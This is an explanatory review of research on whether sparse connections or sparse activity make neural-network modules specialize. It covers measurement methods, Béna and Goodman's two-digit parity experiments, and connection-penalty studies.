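# Connection and Activation Sparsity as Causes of Specialization in Neural Networks

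## What specialization and sparsity mean, and how specialization is measured

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple computing elements, joined by connections whose strengths change during training. A network that has to learn several abilities may develop a separate part for each, which researchers call specialization, or it may use the same elements for all of them. Some explanations attribute specialization to sparsity, which means having few connections or little activity. A sparse network may divide its work because it doesn't have enough connections or activity for every part to handle every ability.

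The experiment in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) gives a network two handwritten digits at once, and the network must answer with one of them. The correct choice depends on whether the digits are both even, both odd, or one of each, so the network has to recognize both. Half of its elements might learn to read the first digit and half the second, with each half sending the other a single bit (odd or even), or every element might help read both digits. The network can be equally accurate either way, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell which arrangement it has learned.

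A unit is a single artificial neuron or, more generally, one coordinate of a layer's activity. A module is a group of units defined by its connections, by a router (a component that chooses which groups process a given input) or by the experimenter's decision. A subtask is a part of the overall task that a network could compute separately, here the recognition of one digit. Specialization is the degree to which a unit or module serves one subtask and not the others. A unit has mixed selectivity if it responds to several task variables at once. For example, it might fire for a 7 in first place and also for any even number in second place. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) adds the requirement that people can comprehend the subtasks. This suits anyone trying to understand a network, but it excludes divisions of labour that no human would think of.

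Modularity can be structural or functional. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections lie within modules rather than between them. Researchers often measure it with a score called Q, which compares the network's wiring with that of a randomly connected network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) proposes a simpler measure for a single module, called isolation, which is the share of the module's total connection weight that stays inside it. Functional modularity is the degree to which modules do distinct jobs. A network can have one kind of modularity without the other. In a task with two digits, two densely connected groups of units with almost no links between them may each learn to read both digits, if both digits reach them. A network without visible clusters in its wiring may still keep its subtasks in different units. To check whether structural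 and functional modules match, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* groups units once by their connections and once by how closely their activities correlate, then scores the agreement between the two groupings.

### Four kinds of scarcity

Connection sparsity means that most possible connections are absent or have strength zero. If only a few links join two modules, neither can pass on everything it receives, so the efficient solution is for each to finish its own subtask and send the other the result. However, even a single link can carry a lot of information if its signal can take many values. And if both modules receive both input digits, cutting the links between the modules leaves each with the same information.

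A shortage of units can also cause specialization. If a module is too small to process both digits, the neighbouring module has to process one of them. But a shortage can instead reduce specialization, because a network with too few units may have to use the same unit for several functions.

The third limit is activation sparsity, which means that most units are inactive on any given input. A unit that rarely fires has fewer occasions to serve unrelated purposes, but this doesn't guarantee specialization either. If exactly 5 of 100 units fire at a time, about 75 million patterns are possible. Any one unit belongs to nearly 3.8 million of them, and those patterns need not have a common meaning.

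Finally, a network may contain many modules but use only a few of them for each input. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Since an expert learns mainly from the tokens it receives, experts that receive different tokens should develop different skills. But a router could sort tokens by an irrelevant property, such as their position in the sentence, and every expert would then receive a sample of every subtask. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) notes that in experiments that damage individual experts, it is also unclear whether damage that looks local reflects functional modularity or comes partly from the routing.

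### Wiring costs and competing experts

The argument from scarcity predates current neural networks. In neuroscience, the argument is roughly that neurons and synapses take a lot of resources to build, maintain and operate, so evolution favoured brains that used fewer resources, and modules emerged as a by-product. Béna and Goodman cite evidence that the total length of wiring in the brain is close to the minimum. They also point out that brains keep resource-intensive long-range connections and a "rich club" of densely interconnected neurons, which saving resources alone would not explain. Brains seem to reflect a trade-off between saving resources and being able to process information.

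In machine learning the early work concerned competition. Around 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from the problem of interference: when one network learns different subtasks on different occasions, the weight changes for one disturb the others, and learning is slow. Their remedy was a set of expert networks plus a gating network, the ancestor of today's router. Whether the experts divided the work turned out to depend on how the designers defined the error. Let d be the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i, and pᵢ the proportion that the gating network assigns to it. Earlier systems compared the target with a blend of all the experts:

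E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Jacobs and colleagues proposed judging each expert separately:

E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Suppose the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts produce 8 and 12. The blend is exactly 10, so the first error is 0 and training leaves both experts as they are, each useful only because the other cancels its mistake. The second error is 4. It falls only if an expert gets closer to 10 by itself, or if the gating network shifts its weight to whichever expert is closer. The system then tends to devote one expert to each case. (For their simulations Jacobs and colleagues used a logarithmic variant that adapts the best-fitting expert fastest.)

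The method was tested on four vowels from 75 speakers, with each vowel described by two numbers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size. All of them reached 90% test accuracy, so specialization sped up learning but did not improve accuracy. In every simulation, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of practically zero.

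*A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, a companion paper by Jacobs and Jordan, trained three expert networks to compete for two visual tasks, identifying an object ("what") and locating it ("where"). One expert had 36 hidden units (units between input and output), one had 18, and one had none. A network without hidden units can solve the "where" task, so the best allocation gave that task to the simplest expert and the "what" task to one of the larger ones. Competition always produced this allocation. *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture* concludes more generally that networks tend to win the tasks that suit their structure. The experiment was a fairly easy test, though, because the gating network received a label naming the current task and did not have to learn that there were two.

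### Selectivity, probing and ablation

The simplest way to look for specialization is to record what a unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used a common index of class selectivity:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class of input that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit with average activity 0.9 for sevens and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. By design, the index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about many classes.

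Probing applies to whole modules. The experimenter freezes the trained network and trains a small separate readout to recover a subtask's answer from one module's activity. If the readout can recover the first digit but not the second, the module carries information about only the first. Béna and Goodman rescale the readout's accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, then subtract the score for one digit from the score for the other. The result runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when the readout recovers both digits equally well.

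Neither method intervenes in the network, and a readout can extract information that the network never uses. Ablation addresses this by removing or silencing a component and measuring which abilities suffer. It needs a control, since removing any large enough set of units does some harm. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 0.5% of a language model's units that localization had linked most strongly to grammar. This had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar test, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units removed, the effects were 15.17% and 12.72%, which is much weaker evidence that the chosen units were special.

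The methods can give conflicting results, as in this hypothetical example. A network with four modules classifies each of two digits with 95% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

| Module removed | Readout from that module alone: digit 1 / digit 2 | Network after removal: digit 1 / digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 12% | 94% / 95% |
| B | 89% / 12% | 93% / 95% |
| C | 60% / 60% | 22% / 21% |
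| D | 12% / 91% | 94% / 15% |
| A and B together | 92% / 13% | 14% / 94% |

Only module D looks specialized by both tests, selectivity and necessity. Module A is selective, since it carries information about the first digit and almost none about the second, but removing it barely affects the network's performance because module B carries the same information. Removing module C severely impairs both abilities, perhaps because all signals pass through it, so C is necessary but not selective.

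Modules A and B illustrate redundancy, in which several parts of a network hold the same information or ability. The network can lose any one of these parts with little harm, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time will underestimate what they carry. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by having features share units. Some units then respond to unrelated things, and removing one of them can damage several abilities at once.

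Trained networks contain real counterparts to modules A and C. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes grammatical function words from content words in a readable way. Removing it changes the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of prediction error), which is negligible. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the feature from all its carriers together. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a procedure from brain imaging to pick out the units in 16 models that responded most to stories about false beliefs or to hard arithmetic. Silencing the top 1% did not hurt the matching ability significantly more than silencing random units. On a mathematics test, silencing the least active units did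 the most harm, and silencing the units picked for arithmetic hurt reasoning about beliefs more than silencing the units picked for beliefs. The belief contrast used only ten stories of each kind, so the procedure may have picked the wrong units, but strong activity was still a poor guide to importance.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides the clearest case of necessity without selectivity. Li and Subramani looked for the parts of five language models responsible for each of six tasks, and compared removing those parts with removing a random set of the same size and composition. When the parts were whole components (attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward blocks that follow them), removing a task's own set usually did more harm than removing the random set. But it hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing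 another task's set did under one selection method, and 5.4 points more under a second. Sets of single neurons were far more specific, but they were unstable. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were among those that recurred across at least half of the task's examples.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units, since it removes them from a network that has already learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that directly rewarded or penalized selectivity. In one image classifier, they cut average class selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and nearly to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. These were small image networks, and class selectivity is only one form of specialization, but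 the experiment shows that a network can perform well with little class selectivity.

Units that are selective for a category are sometimes also necessary for processing it. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing groups of face-selective units in a vision network produced predictable recognition failures, with a correlation of −0.61 between unit activations and the impact of the silencing. In all 17 language models examined in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), ablating neurons chosen for Chinese hurt performance in Chinese more than in English. The experimenters had ranked those neurons by their estimated effect on the model's error, and ranking by how strongly neurons fired gave different results.

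### Double dissociation, mutual information and the choice of scale

If an ablation harms one ability and spares another, the first ability may only be more fragile. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which each of two removals harms a different ability. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains the logic with the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. In the invented table, removing A and B together and removing D form such a pair, but removing A alone and removing D alone do not. A double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial older literature in which distributed networks, with no separable modules in any strong sense, also produced double dissociations.

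Where a network uses only some of its modules at a time, there is also a measure that requires no damage. The mutual information between input class and active module is the amount by which knowing the active module reduces uncertainty about the class:

I(C; M) = H(C) − H(C | M)

H stands for uncertainty in bits. If ten digits are equally common and one module is active for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9, the value is 1 bit. If the choice of module doesn't depend on the digit, the value is 0. A high value shows that the modules are active for different digits, but not that they compute different things, since two identical modules could each take half the digits. The measure can also miss specialization. In the two-digit network, both modules are active on every input, so the value is 0 even if they divide the work cleanly.

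All of these results depend on how large a piece of the network is examined. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) used two separate halves of the same data to score how much neurons matter for reasoning, then compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.059 for single neurons, which is nearly chance. It rose to 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100.

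Specialization can also be measured in subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activity, where each direction mixes many units in fixed proportions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such subspaces in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, using networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with one common type of unit, assigning individual units to two unrelated tasks gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The score was 0.37 after a rotation of the axes and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. The two computations were at least partly separable, although only 30% of the units counted as specialized for one task and most contributed similarly to both. Mixed selectivity in single units is therefore weak evidence against functional modularity, and a constraint that produces specialized units may only be aligning an existing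 separation with individual units.

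## Two modules joined by few connections

A network with two modules is the simplest one for testing whether a shortage of connections causes specialization, because an experimenter can set the exact number of links between the modules. The two-digit experiment does this and has two main versions. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) used modules of 100 units and found strong specialization only when almost all possible links were missing. In their 2025 journal article, Béna and Goodman reduced the modules to 25 units in the main experiment, changed two of their three measures and tried many variations of the task and the network. The two versions reach the same broad conclusion, but their numbers come from different networks and scales.

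### The parity task and the network

Each module receives the image of one digit, D₀ or D₁, and the parities of the two (odd or even) determine which one the network must output:

P = (D₀ + D₁) mod 2

Target = P·D₀ + (1 − P)·D₁

P is the remainder after dividing the sum by 2, so it is 0 if the parities match and 1 if they differ. For 7 and 4 the sum is 11, P is 1 and the target is D₀, the 7. For 7 and 3 the sum is 10, P is 0 and the target is the 3. (In both versions the explanation in words assigns the digits the other way round. The task is equally hard either way, and the 2025 networks learned both assignments.)

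A module can recognize its own digit on its own, but it needs the parity of the other digit, which is one bit, to determine whether its digit is the right answer. The full identity of a digit would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The task therefore has a modular solution that needs very little communication, but the network doesn't have to learn it. One module could instead receive the other digit's full identity and produce every answer by itself.

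Pairs of identical digits are a problem in this design because the answer is the same whichever digit the rule selects. In 2021 Béna and Goodman left them out, along with an equal number of pairs whose parities differ, leaving 40 pairs with the same parity and 40 with different parities. In 2025 they kept the identical pairs.

Both modules are recurrent, meaning that their units feed back into one another and update their activity in steps. In the 2021 version the images stay on for five steps. At each step, a module's new activity depends on its image, on its own previous activity and on the signals arriving from the other module:

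hₜ = tanh(W_in·x + W_rec·hₜ₋₁ + W_link·h′ₜ₋₁ + b)

Here x is the image, h is the module's own activity, h′ is the other module's activity, the W terms are connection weights and b is a constant. The tanh function keeps every activity between −1 and 1. Signals take one step to cross a link, so over five steps even a single link can deliver four continuous values that depend on the other module's image. These values can carry more information than a parity bit.

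Each module also has its own readout with ten outputs, one per digit. The module that produces the largest single output decides the network's answer. Béna and Goodman chose this winner-takes-all rule so that the modules would have to exchange information over the links and not at the output. The rule also affects learning, because after each answer the deciding module receives its corrections directly, while the other module receives them only through the links.

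Training a sparse set of links is hard because nobody knows in advance which of 10,000 possible links will be useful. In 2021 Béna and Goodman used an algorithm called Deep-R, which replaces links during training but keeps their number fixed. Every possible link has a fixed sign, positive or negative, and an adjustable parameter φ. If φ is above zero, the link is active with strength φ. Otherwise it is dormant. Training starts from a random selection of active links. At each step the algorithm adjusts their parameters to reduce the network's error, then adds a small random change to each. When a parameter falls below zero, its link becomes dormant and the algorithm activates another at random. Useful links tend to grow, and weak ones eventually drop out. Deep-R greatly improved performance in networks with very few links, though leaving out the random changes to the parameters made little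 difference. Without Deep-R, poor performance might only have meant that the links were in the wrong places.

### How Q depends on the number of links

The modularity score Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that random wiring would put there. Suppose that each module has n units, all connected to one another, and that a fraction p of the n² possible links exists in each direction. There are then 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Since the modules are equally large, random wiring would put half of the connections inside. The difference is

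Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible link exists, and it approaches 0.5 as the links disappear. It cannot reach 1 with only two modules. The table gives values for the two module sizes.

| Fraction of links p | Links each way, 100-unit modules | Links each way, 25-unit modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | about 69 | 0.40 |
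| 0.01 | 100 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 16 | 1 | 0.498 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | not possible | 0.4999 |

The same value of Q can thus correspond to very different numbers of links. At p = 0.01, each unit in a 100-unit module receives one link from the other module on average, while about three quarters of the units in a 25-unit module receive none.

### The 2021 measures and results

To test for specialization, Béna and Goodman put a bottleneck of five units between each module and its readout. They trained the network on the parity task, then froze everything except the connections from the bottleneck to the readout and retrained those to identify one of the digits. Without the bottleneck, a retrained readout did very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the module's activity still contained so much of the original image that the readout could recognize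 the digit from it. Five units can represent which digit is present but not much of the image.

For the weight-mask measure, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and searched for the 5% of its weights that best recognized a given digit when the other weights were set to zero. The search left the input weights alone. The score is the share of the selected weights that lie in a given module. Such searches can find working subnetworks even in random networks, so they checked that the selections performed substantially better in trained ones. They chose 5% because it was the largest share for which the measure still showed complete specialization in the sparsest network. The curve's high value for the sparsest network is therefore partly a result of calibration, and the evidence is how the curve falls as the number of links grows.

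The correlation measure compares a module's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit. If a module responds only to the first digit, changing the second should barely affect its activity, so the correlation should be high.

All three measures then went into one formula, which compares a module's score for its own digit with its score for the other module's digit:

Specialization = (own − other) / (own + other)

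Specialization rose on all three measures as the number of links fell. On the bottleneck and correlation measures, it began to rise only when Q was above 0.49 (p below 0.01, or fewer than 100 links each way between 100-unit modules). On the weight-mask measure, it rose from the start, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4 (p around 0.11, or about 1,100 links each way).

### Weak specialization in the 2025 experiment

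Béna and Goodman used modules of 25 units in their main 2025 experiment because modules of this size can solve the task with no capacity to spare. They kept the separate inputs and the competing readouts. Their new measures draw on three properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules, as later writers refined it. They used probing to test whether each module carries out only part of the overall function, correlations to test whether it responds only to certain inputs, and ablation to test whether damage to one module leaves another's job unaffected.

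For the ablation test, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules together. They then silenced one module and measured how much worse the new readout became. The result shows which module held information about a digit, but not how much the original parity task depended on that module, which is what an ablation test usually measures. So none of the three measures directly tests necessity in the sense used in the previous section.

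The 2025 scores also rescale chance performance to zero, which the 2021 formula does not do. A module that allows a readout to name its own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 50% accuracy scores 0.31 on the 2021 formula and 0.50 on the newer one. For the network as a whole, the newer score is

F = |F⁰ − F¹| / 2

where F⁰ and F¹ are the two modules' scores, each running from −1 (specialized on one digit) to 1 (specialized on the other). F is 1 if the modules specialize completely on opposite digits. If both specialize on the same digit, F is 0.

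The networks specialized only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, but all three measures rose sharply as Q approached its maximum. Béna and Goodman conclude that imposing moderately high structural modularity does not produce specialized modules, at least in this type of network.

Accuracy moved in the opposite direction. In the supplement to the 2024 preprint, Béna and Goodman report that test accuracy on the parity task rises with p and is only about 60% when links are scarcest. A network that recognized both digits perfectly but chose between them at random would be right about 55% of the time, because the two digits are identical in a tenth of all pairs. The most specialized networks had therefore not learned to have each module send the other a reliable parity bit. Their modules specialized partly because little information could pass between them. With separate inputs and no links, a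 module cannot hold any information about the other digit, so specialization at the sparse end of the curve is close to guaranteed. The informative result is how quickly specialization disappears as links are added.

Removing connections also removes trainable weights, which is a second possible cause of the drop in accuracy. Two 25-unit modules have 1,250 connections inside them and anywhere from 2 to 1,250 between them, so the densest network has almost twice as many recurrent connections as the sparsest. *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the total density fixed. A parameter r moves connections from between modules to within them, from uniform wiring at r = 0 to fully separate modules at r = 1. Modularity still affected the dynamics and computational capabilities of these networks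 of excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

In another experiment with a fixed number of connections, *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) grouped units by the sound frequencies or directions of motion to which they were selective. Performance was the same whether units received recurrent input only from their own group, took 10% of it from other groups, or drew it from all units alike. This result is compatible with the one for the parity task, in which the modules have to communicate to find the answer. It suggests that separating modules does little harm to performance when the task requires little exchange between them and the total number of connections stays the same. The comparison was of performance, so it doesn't show whether the groups became more specialized.

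### Whether there is a threshold

The curves do not establish a threshold density of links below which modules suddenly specialize. They look sharp partly because Q is very compressed near its maximum. For small p, Q is approximately 0.5 − p, so going from 100 links each way to a single link in the 100-unit network raises Q only from 0.49 to 0.4999.

The choice of axis can make a gradual rise look like a sudden one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that specialization rose by 0.25 with each tenfold reduction in links, from 0 at p = 1 to 1 at p = 0.0001. On a logarithmic axis of p, this would be a straight line with no threshold. If the same data were plotted against Q, specialization would reach only 0.25 at Q = 0.41 and 0.5 at Q = 0.49, and the second half of the rise would take place in the last fiftieth of the scale.

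Béna and Goodman note that the relationship is clearer when p is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where specialization falls more gradually as communication becomes denser. Their 2021 values of 0.01 and 0.11 are the points where a rise becomes noticeable on particular measures. A more sensitive measure or a different threshold for "noticeable" would change these values.

The negative result doesn't depend on the choice of axis. In 2021 Béna and Goodman found little or no specialization at Q = 0.35, which corresponds to about 1,800 of 10,000 possible links in each direction. Such a network is clearly modular by ordinary standards. They concluded from this result that a map of the brain's connections is not enough to tell which functions its regions perform.

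The links probably must be so scarce because the fraction of missing links limits information only indirectly. In a 100-unit network at p = 0.01, 99% of the possible links are absent, but each of the remaining 100 can deliver four useful values in five steps, while the modular solution needs only one bit. The training objective does not penalize a module for also receiving the other digit's identity, so training does not push the network to keep communication to that minimum when the links can carry much more.

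### Separate inputs, shared inputs and module size

For their 2025 article, Béna and Goodman ran a large set of simulations in three architectures, varying the number of links, the number of units per module and the similarity of the two digits. In the separate architecture, each module receives its own digit and has its own readout. In the fused architecture, each module receives its own digit, but both feed a common readout. In the shared architecture, both modules receive both digits and feed a common readout.

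When the inputs are separate, specialization depends mainly on the number of links, as expected, since a module can learn about the other digit only through them. When both modules receive both digits, specialization is much weaker overall and depends mainly on the number of units per module. It then appears at the size where one module can no longer recognize both digits, which Béna and Goodman describe as a threshold in computational capacity.

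This second threshold has a clearer rationale than the one for links, but the published maps do not give it a general value. Each map averages over the variable it doesn't display, and its logarithmic colour scale goes down to a specialization of 0.01, so it also shows differences between very weak levels. The critical size must also depend on how hard the subtasks are, since two modules just large enough to read a pair of clean digits might be too small to read noisy ones.

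Similar subtasks work against specialization. Béna and Goodman varied the covariance of the two digits, which in practice changes how often they match, and found that high covariance prevented specialization. Part of this effect may come from how the score is calculated. If the digits match in 70% of pairs, a readout that identifies a module's own digit perfectly can give the same answer for the other digit and be right 70% of the time. After rescaling for chance, the module's specialization would be at most about 0.33 on such pairs, even with no connections between the modules. But correlation also changes what is worth learning, because information about one digit helps identify the other. Correlated variables favour mixed selectivity in single units for the same reason.

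Specialization was stronger when the subtasks differed more, as when the two modules received handwritten letters from sets with no letters in common. Learning to read one set then helps less with the other, and a module that had to read both would need more capacity. Béna and Goodman compare this setup to combining sight and hearing.

### Bottlenecks and competing readouts

Adding a bottleneck of five units before the output also increased specialization. Béna and Goodman suggest that a narrow output layer can do less of the computation, so the modules have to do more of it. They had met a related problem in 2021, when a powerful readout could recognize digits from an untrained module.

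Separate, competing readouts reduced specialization. One module often took over most of the decisions, and a module that makes every decision needs the identity of both digits. Béna and Goodman recorded how often each module produced the final answer during training, and found that networks with more connections between the modules tended to rely more on one module. One module may come to dominate partly because the module that decides is the one that receives corrections directly, so a small early lead could grow.

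Such a network does divide its work, with one module making decisions and the other supplying information. The measures don't detect this because they only test for a division by digit. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that one could call this a form of specialization.

A common readout made the modules consistently more specialized, and the networks no longer needed such extreme limits on links or units. The main experiment, which found weak specialization at Q above 0.4, used competing readouts, which were less favourable to specialization. It is still good evidence that high structural modularity can fail to produce specialization, but the amount of sparsity that specialization seemed to require was partly due to the winner-takes-all rule. A designer who wanted specialized modules could change the readout before removing nearly all the links.

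### How specialization changes over time

So far each network has had a single score, but the modules are recurrent, so their activity changes from step to step. Béna and Goodman therefore also measured specialization at every step in the fused architecture. They first showed the network static images and varied the step at which the modules began to communicate. Before communication, each module carried information about its own digit. In networks with many links, specialization dropped sharply as soon as communication began, then stayed roughly level. They attribute this to a static image providing all of its information at once, which leaves the modules little to gain from further communication.

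To test this explanation, they added fresh noise to the images at every step. The published example code mixes each image with randomly chosen pixels from other images in the same training batch. Each step then provides some new information about the underlying digit, so continued communication becomes useful. As they expected, specialization in densely linked networks kept falling after the initial drop, particularly when the noise was strong.

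In a third experiment, the modules could communicate throughout, but each digit emerged from pure noise at a separate random time. The networks had 1, 10 or 100 links between the modules. While neither digit was visible, neither module specialized. When the first digit appeared, both modules began to specialize on it, because the other module had nothing else to process. Once both digits were visible, each module shifted towards its own digit, and then specialization declined again. With more links, modules shifted towards the other digit faster and lost their specialization faster when both digits were present.

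The timing of a measurement therefore matters. A module may carry information about one digit early on and about both digits a few steps later, even though its connections have not changed. The network score F can also be misleading while only one digit is visible. Both modules may then be strongly specialized on that digit, but F is close to 0 because it is high only when the modules specialize on opposite digits. Béna and Goodman conclude that a fixed notion of specialization is probably too simple, and that researchers should describe how specialization develops as information arrives.

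### Limits of the toy task and related models

The experiment uses two modules and two subtasks designed to be separable. This simplicity strengthens the evidence that structural modularity doesn't guarantee specialization, because one counterexample is enough and a task with such an obvious modular solution should have been an easy case. The values of p and n at which specialization appeared are much less likely than this claim to carry over to other networks. Béna and Goodman also mention the opposite argument, that such a simple setup may itself keep specialization from emerging.

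Their measures compare only the two modules they built into the network. If the network separated its subtasks into two groups of units that each spanned both modules, the scores would be low even though the computations were separate. They trained only by supervised learning with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. They also did not test whether a specialized module could be reused in a new task. Networks whose units send brief pulses would have a very different capacity per connection.

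No independent group seems to have repeated the digit experiment, but *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* presents related theoretical work. It analyses linear modules, whose course of learning can be worked out mathematically. It starts from a similar observation, that a designer can make an architecture modular but can't guarantee that the modules will specialize, and then examines what a dataset and a network need for specialization to succeed.

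Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, limited shared information directly, without restricting the network's connections. They divided the units of a recurrent network into subgroups and trained it to perform a task while minimizing the mutual information between the subgroups' activities. One task was to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief input pulses. The other was to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals.

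Mutual information between large groups of units is hard to calculate, so Tomoda and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. This estimator assigns a score T to each pair of activity patterns x and y, one from each subgroup, and learns to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Î = E_joint[T(x, y)] − log E_independent[exp T(x, y)]

E_joint is the average over patterns that occurred together, and E_independent is the average over patterns drawn separately. If the subgroups are unrelated, real pairs look the same as random ones and the estimate is near zero. The more the subgroups share, the better the estimator can distinguish the two kinds of pair. The main network adjusts its weights to lower both the estimate and its error on the task. A weak estimator can miss a relationship between the subgroups, so a low estimate does not prove that they are independent.

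Tomoda and colleagues report high task performance with clear functional modularity but only moderate structural modularity. The functional division, measured through correlations in activity, appeared earlier in training than the structural division in the weights. They infer that function probably drove the change in structure. The order alone cannot establish this, particularly because the training objective acted on activity and changed the weights only in order to change activity. But the experiment shows that networks can divide functionally without first losing almost all the connections between their parts. This fits the view that scarce links matter in the digit task mainly because they restrict what the modules can share.

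Rewarding information transfer between subnetworks can favour differentiation, just as penalizing overlap can. According to Tomoda and colleagues, an earlier study by Yamaguti and Tsuda (2015) evolved coupled systems of oscillators to maximize transfer entropy between two subnetworks, and the subnetworks became different from each other. Transfer entropy is the amount by which one system's past improves predictions of another system's future, beyond what the other system's own past provides. Two subnetworks with identical activity have high mutual information but zero transfer entropy, because the past of one adds nothing to predictions based on the past of the other.

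The same distinction is useful when comparing these networks with the brain's two hemispheres, which are also densely wired internally and joined by a much narrower connection, the corpus callosum. The digit experiments suggest that a narrow connection alone would not make two such halves specialize. With different inputs, the result depends on how much information crosses between the halves and when, whereas with the same inputs it depends more on whether one half has the capacity to do both jobs.

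## Penalties on the number and length of connections in an undivided network

In the experiments with two modules, Béna and Goodman set the boundary between the modules in advance. A designer can also leave the network undivided and penalize every connection. Training then tends to keep only the connections that reduce the error by more than the penalty they add. The remaining connections may or may not form parts that serve different subtasks.

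The usual way to charge for connections is to add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

Loss = task error + λ · Σ |w|^γ

The sum runs over all the weights w, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ sets its form. The penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values when γ = 1 (L1, or the lasso) and the sum of their squares when γ = 2 (L2).

### Why L1 removes connections and L2 only shrinks them

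Take a single weight w whose best value for the task is a, where a is positive, and let the task error be ½(w − a)². With an L1 penalty of λ|w|, the loss is lowest at

w = a − λ if a is greater than λ, and w = 0 otherwise.

With an L2 penalty of λw², it is lowest at

w = a / (1 + 2λ)

The table shows the results for λ = 0.1.

| Best value for the task | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
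| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

The L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, λ, however small the weight is. The task pulls the last weight in the table away from zero with a force of at most 0.05, which is less than λ = 0.1, so the weight stays at zero. The L2 penalty pulls with a force of 2λw, which shrinks to zero as the weight does, so even a very weak pull from the task is enough to keep the weight from reaching zero. L2 therefore tends to leave many weak connections, while L1 removes the weak ones and takes a fixed amount off the others. A penalty with γ = 0.5 favours removing weak connections even more than L1 does, because its pull grows as a weight approaches zero.

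A penalty on connections can favour either sharing units between subtasks or separating them. If two subtasks need the same intermediate result, computing it once takes fewer connections than computing it twice, so the penalty can favour sharing. But a unit that serves both subtasks needs outgoing connections for both, and if it contributes little to the second, the penalty on those extra connections may outweigh the benefit. Which effect is stronger depends on the subtasks and on where in the network the unit sits.

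### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested such penalties on a network that learned five rules at once. The network receives two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and has to output the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). For example, 100 + 50 gives 22 instead of 150. The rules share three fully connected hidden layers of 300 units each, but each rule has its own seven output units. Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks in each condition on 2,500 pairs of numbers and tested them on another 2,500.

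To find out which weights contributed to each rule, the researchers silenced each of the 194,700 weights in turn and measured how much the outputs for that rule changed. In each layer, they selected the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was practically zero. They then silenced all the other weights together and tested the remaining network on all five rules. This test shows whether the selected weights are sufficient for a rule, whereas the usual ablation experiment shows whether they are necessary.

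The subnetworks selected for one rule kept much of the full network's accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. Shi and colleagues also calculated a specialization score, M, from the importance of each weight. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's importance that belong to the five rules, its own score is

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for only two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. M is the average of these scores over a layer's selected weights, with more important weights counting for more. M is unrelated to Q, which depends only on the wiring.

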